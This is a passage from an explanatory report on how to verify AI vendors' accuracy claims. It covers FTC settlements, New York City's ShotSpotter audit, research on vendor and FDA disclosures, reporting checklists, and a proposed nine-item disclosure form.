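Workado and Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Pieces denies wrongdoing, and so does Evolv, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. No judge weighed the evidence in any of these cases, and settling can be cheaper than fighting, especially when there is no fine. A settlement is therefore weak evidence that a company did what the regulator alleged.

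The evidence behind the complaints is stronger where outsiders can check it. The Norwegian students' results, NIST's tables and the longer Evolv report exist independently of the FTC. The number of faces IntelliVision used and Evolv's alleged editing of the report are harder to confirm, because the public mainly has the FTC's account. That account still deserves some weight, since investigators could demand documents and the companies could have disputed it in court.

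The FTC can also cancel its orders, as it did in December 2025 with its year-old order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first result of a July 2025 White House plan for the agency to review all its final orders and change or drop any that burden AI innovation too much. That review includes the orders against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv.

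But Rytr is a poor guide to what will happen to them, because the case against it was not about accuracy. Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order for Burdening AI Innovation* explains that the FTC had objected to a tool for generating customer reviews, which it said people would use to post fake ones. Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025, had opposed that order from the start but fully supported the one against Evolv. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it said it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

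### ShotSpotter and the New York City audit

A public body that buys an AI product can check it without accusing anyone of deception. New York City's police use ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 microphones for detecting gunfire. Software picks out likely shots, company staff review the audio, usually within a minute, and the police receive an alert. The city had paid $45.4 million for the service by June 2023. The city's comptroller, who audits its spending, published a review of the service in June 2024.

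The police contract requires a score of at least 90 percent. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives the formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

The formula doesn't measure sensitivity, because it counts every alert as a correct detection, including alerts for fireworks. In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78 percent. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90 percent.

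The auditors divided the number of confirmed shootings by the number of alerts, which measures something closer to positive predictive value. The police counted a shooting as confirmed if they found evidence such as bullet casings, video, a victim or a witness, or if somebody had called 911 to report it. These are the results for June 2023:

| Outcome when police arrived | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
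| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| All alerts | 940 | 100% |

In the months the auditors sampled, 8 to 20 percent of ShotSpotter's alerts were confirmed as shootings. The share was at most 13 percent in the first half of 2023, yet ShotSpotter scored above 90 percent under the contract's formula in all five boroughs. Both figures can be right because false alarms don't lower the contract score and missed shootings don't lower the auditors' figure.

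ShotSpotter's owner, SoundThinking, replied that the audit had focused on the wrong measures, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police also reject confirmed shootings as a measure, saying that evidence may turn up after officers have left the scene, but they do not record how often that happens. The objection is serious because an unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shooting. The share of June alerts that were correct could be anywhere from 13 percent, if no unconfirmed alert was a real shooting, to 95 percent, if all of them were. The audit's evidence cannot narrow that range, but a figure near the top seems unlikely given how many kinds of evidence count as confirmation.

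The same data suggest that the contract score overstates how many shootings ShotSpotter detects. If 20 percent of Manhattan's alerts in February 2022 were confirmable shootings, the highest share the auditors found in any month, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 and missed 30, a sensitivity of about 41 percent instead of 78. This estimate is rough because the 20 percent comes from a different month and covers the whole city.

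The police argue that even an imperfect alert gets officers to the scene sooner. The auditors found that in June 2023 officers responded to ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. Arriving 1 minute 38 seconds sooner benefits someone who has been shot, but the advantage is much smaller than the five minutes in publicly available data. Officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm.

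The comptroller's office later overstated its own finding. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Comptroller Brad Lander said that false positives sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". The audit had classed only 5 percent of the June alerts as unfounded, and another 82 percent may or may not have been gunfire. Lander had sent the contract renewal back because it broke the city's purchasing rules, and said the audit played no part in that decision.

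## What companies disclose and which rules would make claims checkable

The FTC and New York City's auditors could demand records, but most buyers have to rely on what a company publishes or chooses to tell them. Several research teams have reviewed these disclosures to see how much a reader could check.

### Vendors' answers to public buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard form, the FactSheet, for companies that want to sell AI to its members. Its 23 open questions include how the company measures performance and what results it gets. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied the 39 FactSheets that companies had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. To score 3 for performance, a company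 had to describe its test and the results, and say who ran the test and when it retests.

None of the 39 companies scored 3. Twenty-one gave no results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure such as "accuracy". Others gave a number without describing the test behind it, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One company admitted that its chatbot's precision was 79.5 percent, below its target of 90 percent, but did not explain how it measured this. None reported results on a public test set. Companies were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 got the top score on that.

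Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Some vendors worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records requests. Others had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and could not describe training data they had never seen. That is a fair reason to leave the training question blank, but a company can test its finished product without knowing what data the model was trained on.

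The sample probably overstates how much the industry discloses, because these companies chose to take part in a disclosure scheme. But vendors treat the forms as public, so some may tell a serious buyer more in private.

Disclosure also varies by type of product. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, a 2026 study of veterinary AI, found that 36.8 percent of imaging software vendors reported specific accuracy figures, compared with only 2.1 percent of vendors of text generators and AI scribes.

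### Published studies of approved products

Medical imaging companies have a better record. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 radiology products with a CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union. As of March 2023, 66 percent had at least one such study, compared with 36 percent of the 100 products in an earlier review in 2020. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share rose from 39 to 81 percent, so the increase did not come only from new products.

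The share of papers independent of the vendor fell from 49 percent in the earlier review to 45 percent among papers added since, a change that could be due to chance. The number of independent papers still rose from 116 to about 300 because there were many more papers overall. Most papers measured how accurate the software was by itself. Only 31 percent of products had evidence about the effects of using them, such as effects on radiologists' decisions, patients' health or costs.

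A third of the products had no published study. EU law required their makers to submit clinical evidence to get the CE mark, but that evidence is not public. Antonissen and colleagues point out that peer-reviewed papers are therefore often the only evidence a hospital can see. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked products, including Transpara and Vara, the two products in the large breast screening studies. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent of the possible points.

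### What US device approvals reveal

The FDA publishes a summary of its reasons for letting each medical device onto the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023.

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 47% |
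| Number of patients or scans tested | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 76% |
| Specificity | 78% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people tested | 96% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, because sensitivity doesn't apply to software that only sharpens images or measures an organ. Missing sample sizes are harder to justify. Among devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. If half of 300 patients had the disease and the software detected 90 percent of those cases, the margin of error for its sensitivity would be about five percentage points either way.

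Newer summaries are only somewhat better. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six topics, including fairness and performance at more than one site. They found that the share of summaries covering at least three topics did not rise significantly over those years, though the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13 to 34 percent.

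Salih and colleagues report that 25 percent of summaries had no evidence on any of the six topics. That figure is too low because it leaves out 586 summaries they had excluded for having no such evidence. Including those raises the share to 65 percent. Of all the summaries, including those 586, only about one in six had evidence that the product worked across several hospitals, devices or outside datasets.

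A public summary that omits the sample size shows a lack of transparency, but it doesn't show that the test was small or that the company never did one. *The illusion of safety*, a 2025 review of public FDA documents, says that many AI tools enter clinical use "without rigorous evaluation". Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston think such conclusions confuse how rigorously a company tested its device with how much of the test the public can see. They draw this distinction in *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*.

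Diab and Lotter have both worked on FDA-cleared devices. In their experience, Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, the agency expects test data from several hospitals that had no part in training the software. They suspect that nearly all AI products that take measurements from scans were tested on real patients' data, even where the summary doesn't mention it. Both are well informed but have a stake in the system, and the FDA could confirm or refute their account by publishing more of what it receives. Even if they are right, a hospital choosing a product cannot use the results of a rigorous test it has never seen.

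The problem also exists in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined tests of the software working alone for 20 products approved there. None came with the patients' nationality or ethnicity, sex and age, and for 16 the only patient information was the number of patients.

Advertising can also differ from what the regulator reviewed. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their FDA summaries. For 15 devices, the company advertised AI features that the summary did not support. The study checked only whether devices used AI, so it does not show how often advertised accuracy figures differ from those the FDA reviewed.

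### Two checklists for researchers

Researchers have written several checklists for reporting tests of AI. STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately software diagnoses disease. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests, and more than 240 people helped agree on it, according to Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. RAVE, set out by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) in *RAVE Checklist*, makes 15 recommendations for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Here is what each requires on the points that have mattered most in this history.

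| | STARD-AI | RAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software version number | Description of the deployment |
| Test data | Source, place, dates, how researchers chose patients | All data sources, with summary statistics |
| Definition of an error | Reference standard and thresholds | Matching crash definitions for cars and people |
| Human baseline | Nothing specific | How researchers matched it to the fleet |
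| Amount of testing | Planned sample size, number of patients at each stage | Crashes per unit of exposure |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or similar | Statistical tests or similar |
| Unpublished tests | Registration and study plan | Reasons for the choice of analyses |
| Funding | Funders, their role, commercial interests | Nothing specific |
| Outside access | Whether data and code are available | Enough detail to repeat the analysis with the same data |

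The gap in STARD-AI is serious for claims that AI outperforms doctors. A study could satisfy every item without reporting how long the radiologists had or whether they saw the patient's history. RAVE covers the human baseline well but makes no recommendation about funding, although seven of the 15 people who wrote it worked for developers of driverless vehicles. Two were from Cruise, which had still not released the mileage that the Insurance Institute needed to calculate the company's crash rate.

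TRIPOD+AI is a related guideline for models that estimate a patient's risk, such as Epic's sepsis alarm. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends TRIPOD+AI for reporting how researchers developed and internally tested a model, and STARD for comparing the accuracy of finished tests. A company would need to follow both to claim that its risk model beats existing tests.

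Researchers can ignore a checklist or fill it in badly. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, nine entries are blank, including those for sample size, registration, funding, commercial interests and data availability, though the study itself may contain some of that information. Neither STARD-AI nor RAVE applies to advertisements, where most people see accuracy claims.

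### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law with a rule on accuracy. Article 15 requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to state its accuracy and the accuracy metric in the instructions for use. The full test reports go into technical documentation, which the authorities can demand but hospitals and the public generally cannot. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (2026) notes that for medical products, the Act and the EU's device rules together determine what this documentation contains. The Act doesn't require a human baseline, and its accuracy duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

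No company has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

American device law leaves more to the company and the regulator. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the most common route to market, 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the device's label typically includes a summary of the company's testing, but the reviews of FDA summaries show that such a summary can contain very little. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 calls transparency an important factor but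 does not require it.

The FDA later asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real-world use, and the American College of Radiology (2025) was among those that replied. Such measurements would help because a device's accuracy may change after it is sold, a problem that no label can solve.

The federal crash-reporting order requires driverless-car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and three colleagues, all Waymo employees, call for every developer to release its mileage. They say that, to their knowledge, only Waymo had done so by December 2025. Requiring this is a good idea, even though Waymo would have to do nothing new and its rivals would be opened to scrutiny.

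Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also argue that publishing total mileage is not enough, and cite a study of one company's cars in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved to busier streets, where the human crash rate was more than 30 percent above the average. Comparing them with a single human crash rate for the whole county would have made the cars look too good at first and too bad later. The researchers therefore recommend publishing mileage by small area, as Waymo does. They also want the human benchmark published in advance, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the result.

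Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the most advanced AI models to verify developers' claims about safety and security. These audits would cover a model's unreliability if its errors could harm people, so they might cover a false claim about medical advice. They usually wouldn't cover a claim that a model transcribes better than a professional or leads a mathematics benchmark, so a company could pass an audit with a misleading accuracy figure on its website.

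### Nine things a company would have to state

A rule that made accuracy claims checkable could be fairly short. Each item below would have exposed at least one of the problems that outsiders had to discover, or made it much easier to spot.

| Item | What the company states | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact version, settings, tools and computing time | OpenAI's released o3 scored about 10 percent on FrontierMath, after a demonstration at 25 |
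| Test data | Where the data came from, how the company chose them, how they differ from customers' data | Workado's figure came from academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy |
| Definition of an error | What counts as an error and who decided the right answers | Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a national figure that included milder ones |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, and what time, information and aids they had | The doctors Microsoft tested could not look anything up |
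| Exposure | Number of examples, patients or miles | Cruise and Zoox had released no mileage |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for every headline figure | Tesla's 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident were too few to compare with people |
| Failed and unpublished tests | Every test of the product, and how many versions the company tried | Meta tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4 |
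| Funding | Who paid, who chose the design, who could edit the report | The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped shape an "independent" test |
| Access for outsiders | Results for each example, and permission to test the product and publish | None of 16 claims about compressed models came with question-by-question results |

Results for each example are the most useful of these disclosures. If a company publishes a file with the software's answer, the right answer and a few facts about each case, outsiders can recount the errors, calculate the margin of error and check whether the product does worse for some groups. They can also apply a different definition of an error, as far as the recorded facts allow.

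The item on failed and unpublished tests is the hardest to enforce, because only the company knows what it left out. Medical researchers deal with this by registering a trial before they run it, so others can notice if the results never appear. Companies could register the tests they plan to use in advertising. They could still try the product informally first, but registration would at least fix the test data and the scoring rule in advance.

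Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that a record can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, if a program stops reading a file halfway through, a genuine record of what it read can still mislead anyone who thinks it covers the whole file. They propose attaching three statements to every important record: whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Those statements would have helped with Evolv's shorter public report, which did not show how often the scanner missed knives.

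### Workado's claim, rewritten

Workado's "98 percent accurate" makes a good test of the form, because the FTC's complaint and the students' thesis supply most of the entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | A public model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis, unchanged |
| Test data | Academic text for the 98 percent figure. Workado did no test on marketing copy |
| Definition of an error | The model wrongly labels a text as written by a person or by AI |
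| Human baseline | None, because the claim does not compare the product with people |
| Exposure | The number of texts in each test, by type and by author |
| Uncertainty | With 1,000 texts in each test, about 0.9 points either way for academic text and 2.7 for other text |
| Failed and unpublished tests | At best 74.5 percent accurate on other text, where the model caught 53 percent of AI writing |
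| Funding | The students tested their own model. Workado had no part in the test |
| Access for outsiders | The thesis and the model are public |

The advertisement could be one sentence instead of nine lines, with a link to the form: "Labels 98 percent of academic texts correctly, but at best 75 percent of other texts, and misses nearly half of the AI writing among those." That claim would have been true. It would probably have sold fewer subscriptions at $49 a month, but a university that only wanted to check research abstracts might still have been interested.

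Nearly all the lines on the form would be empty for the FactSheet claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and only the vendor could fill them in. A buyer could send the vendor the blank form and learn a good deal from the response. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using FactSheets in much the same way, to start a conversation rather than to settle the question.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

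Vendors object that disclosure would help their competitors. In an interview with Kuehnert and colleagues, one said of the company's methods, "That's our edge." But the nine items concern only tests, so a company can report what it tested and how often the product was wrong while keeping its prompts, training settings and source code secret. Honest results do reveal weak spots that rivals may use in their sales pitches, but buyers need to know about them too.

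Some evidence has to remain confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend handling it as financial auditing does, with an outsider who sees the private records and publishes a conclusion. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company could correct factual mistakes in the report but not influence its conclusions. This is reasonable for a company's security arrangements but usually unnecessary for an ordinary accuracy figure, because the company could publish the results.

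Patient privacy is a better reason for withholding scans than for withholding the software's answers, as with Google's mammography study. Adding details such as age, hospital and date to a list of answers increases the privacy risk, because an unusual combination could identify a patient. Researchers can group ages and drop dates, as long as they say so. The German screening study released anonymised data on individual women, and the London eye test kept the photographs on the researchers' own server and ran the companies' software there. Detailed location records of Waymo's mileage could similarly show where passengers went, but publishing totals for small areas avoids most of that risk.

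Small companies have a stronger complaint about cost. Among the vendors interviewed for the FactSheet study, one was a single person and several had 50 or fewer staff. But most of the nine items cost almost nothing for a company that has already run a proper test, because it only has to write down what it did. A company that has run no test lacks the substantiation that American law requires for an objective claim, and it can avoid the expense by not advertising a number.

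A human baseline can cost more than testing the software, because it means paying several qualified people to do the same task under fair conditions. It seems fair to require one only from companies that claim to match or beat people. The amount of evidence required could also depend on the stakes, with less required for a tool that sorts meeting notes than for one that clears mammograms without a radiologist. Diab and Lotter apply the same principle to radiology, according to Carey. They would require prospective studies for software that interprets scans on its own, but would still accept tests on stored scans for software that assists a radiologist.

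### Leaked tests, gaming and compulsory comparisons

Developers can spoil a public test by training on it, as some seem to have done with the speech recordings on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Hiding the test set prevents this, but it also keeps outsiders from looking for mistakes like those Epoch AI eventually found in FrontierMath. One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions from the start, let a few outside experts check the rest, and release everything once the test is retired. The organisation that runs the test should also limit how often a company can submit, because a company that can try 27 versions and report only the best will get an inflated score even on hidden questions.

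Auditors need to be independent of the companies they check. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors from 0 to 3 according to who controls and pays them. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and an outside firm that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if somebody else appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access. Two other aspects of an audit are graded in the same way, and the lowest grade is the overall grade, so an audit by an outsider still gets a low grade if the auditor has to trust the company's own logs. The scale is meant for AI agents, but who pays the auditor matters for any product. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry.

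AI judges raise a further difficulty, because several of them may make the same mistakes. If n judges' mistakes have a correlation of ρ with one another, Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that the panel is worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent opinions. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 opinions, and no number of judges is worth more than two. They cite a study in which nine judges from seven families of models were worth about two. A company that reports "nine AI judges agreed" should therefore get little more credit than for a second opinion, and a check by people on a sample of the cases would add more than a tenth judge.

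Any disclosure rule also leaves a company free to choose a test that suits its product. It could fill in all nine items truthfully for an easy set of scans, and its figure would still not be comparable with a rival's. Diab and Lotter's proposed third-party performance database would help only if the entries came from the same test.

Head-to-head tests solve this by running every product on the same unseen data. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* sets out how to organise one. The researchers define the use, find all the products approved for it, and set the required sensitivity and specificity before they start. The data must include enough of the most dangerous cases, and enough cases from groups with poor health, to measure accuracy on both. The study should be registered like a clinical trial. Participating companies agree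 in advance to be named in the published results, and the researchers publish the list of companies they invited. They repeat the test as new products and versions appear.

This leaves out companies that decline, and in London 17 of the 25 invited companies did not take part. Cleland and colleagues accept that risk and recommend that journals require named products and that policymakers encourage such studies. A large buyer can go further without any new law by considering only products that have been through the test. Most companies would have a strong reason to agree if the buyer were a national screening programme, because it is a valuable customer. The programme could pay for the test with money it would otherwise spend on the wrong product, and a small company with good software would be considered on the same terms as a large one.

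The case for compulsion is weaker where customers are small and uses vary. No single buyer of speech recognition or chatbots can demand a common test, and a test suited to court reporting would be of little use to a call centre. For these products, a public body could maintain a few hidden test sets for common uses, much as NIST does for face recognition, and companies that advertise accuracy could be required to submit their products for testing. IntelliVision's case suggests that publishing the results is not enough, because customers may never look them up. A rule could also require the advertisement to link to the results.
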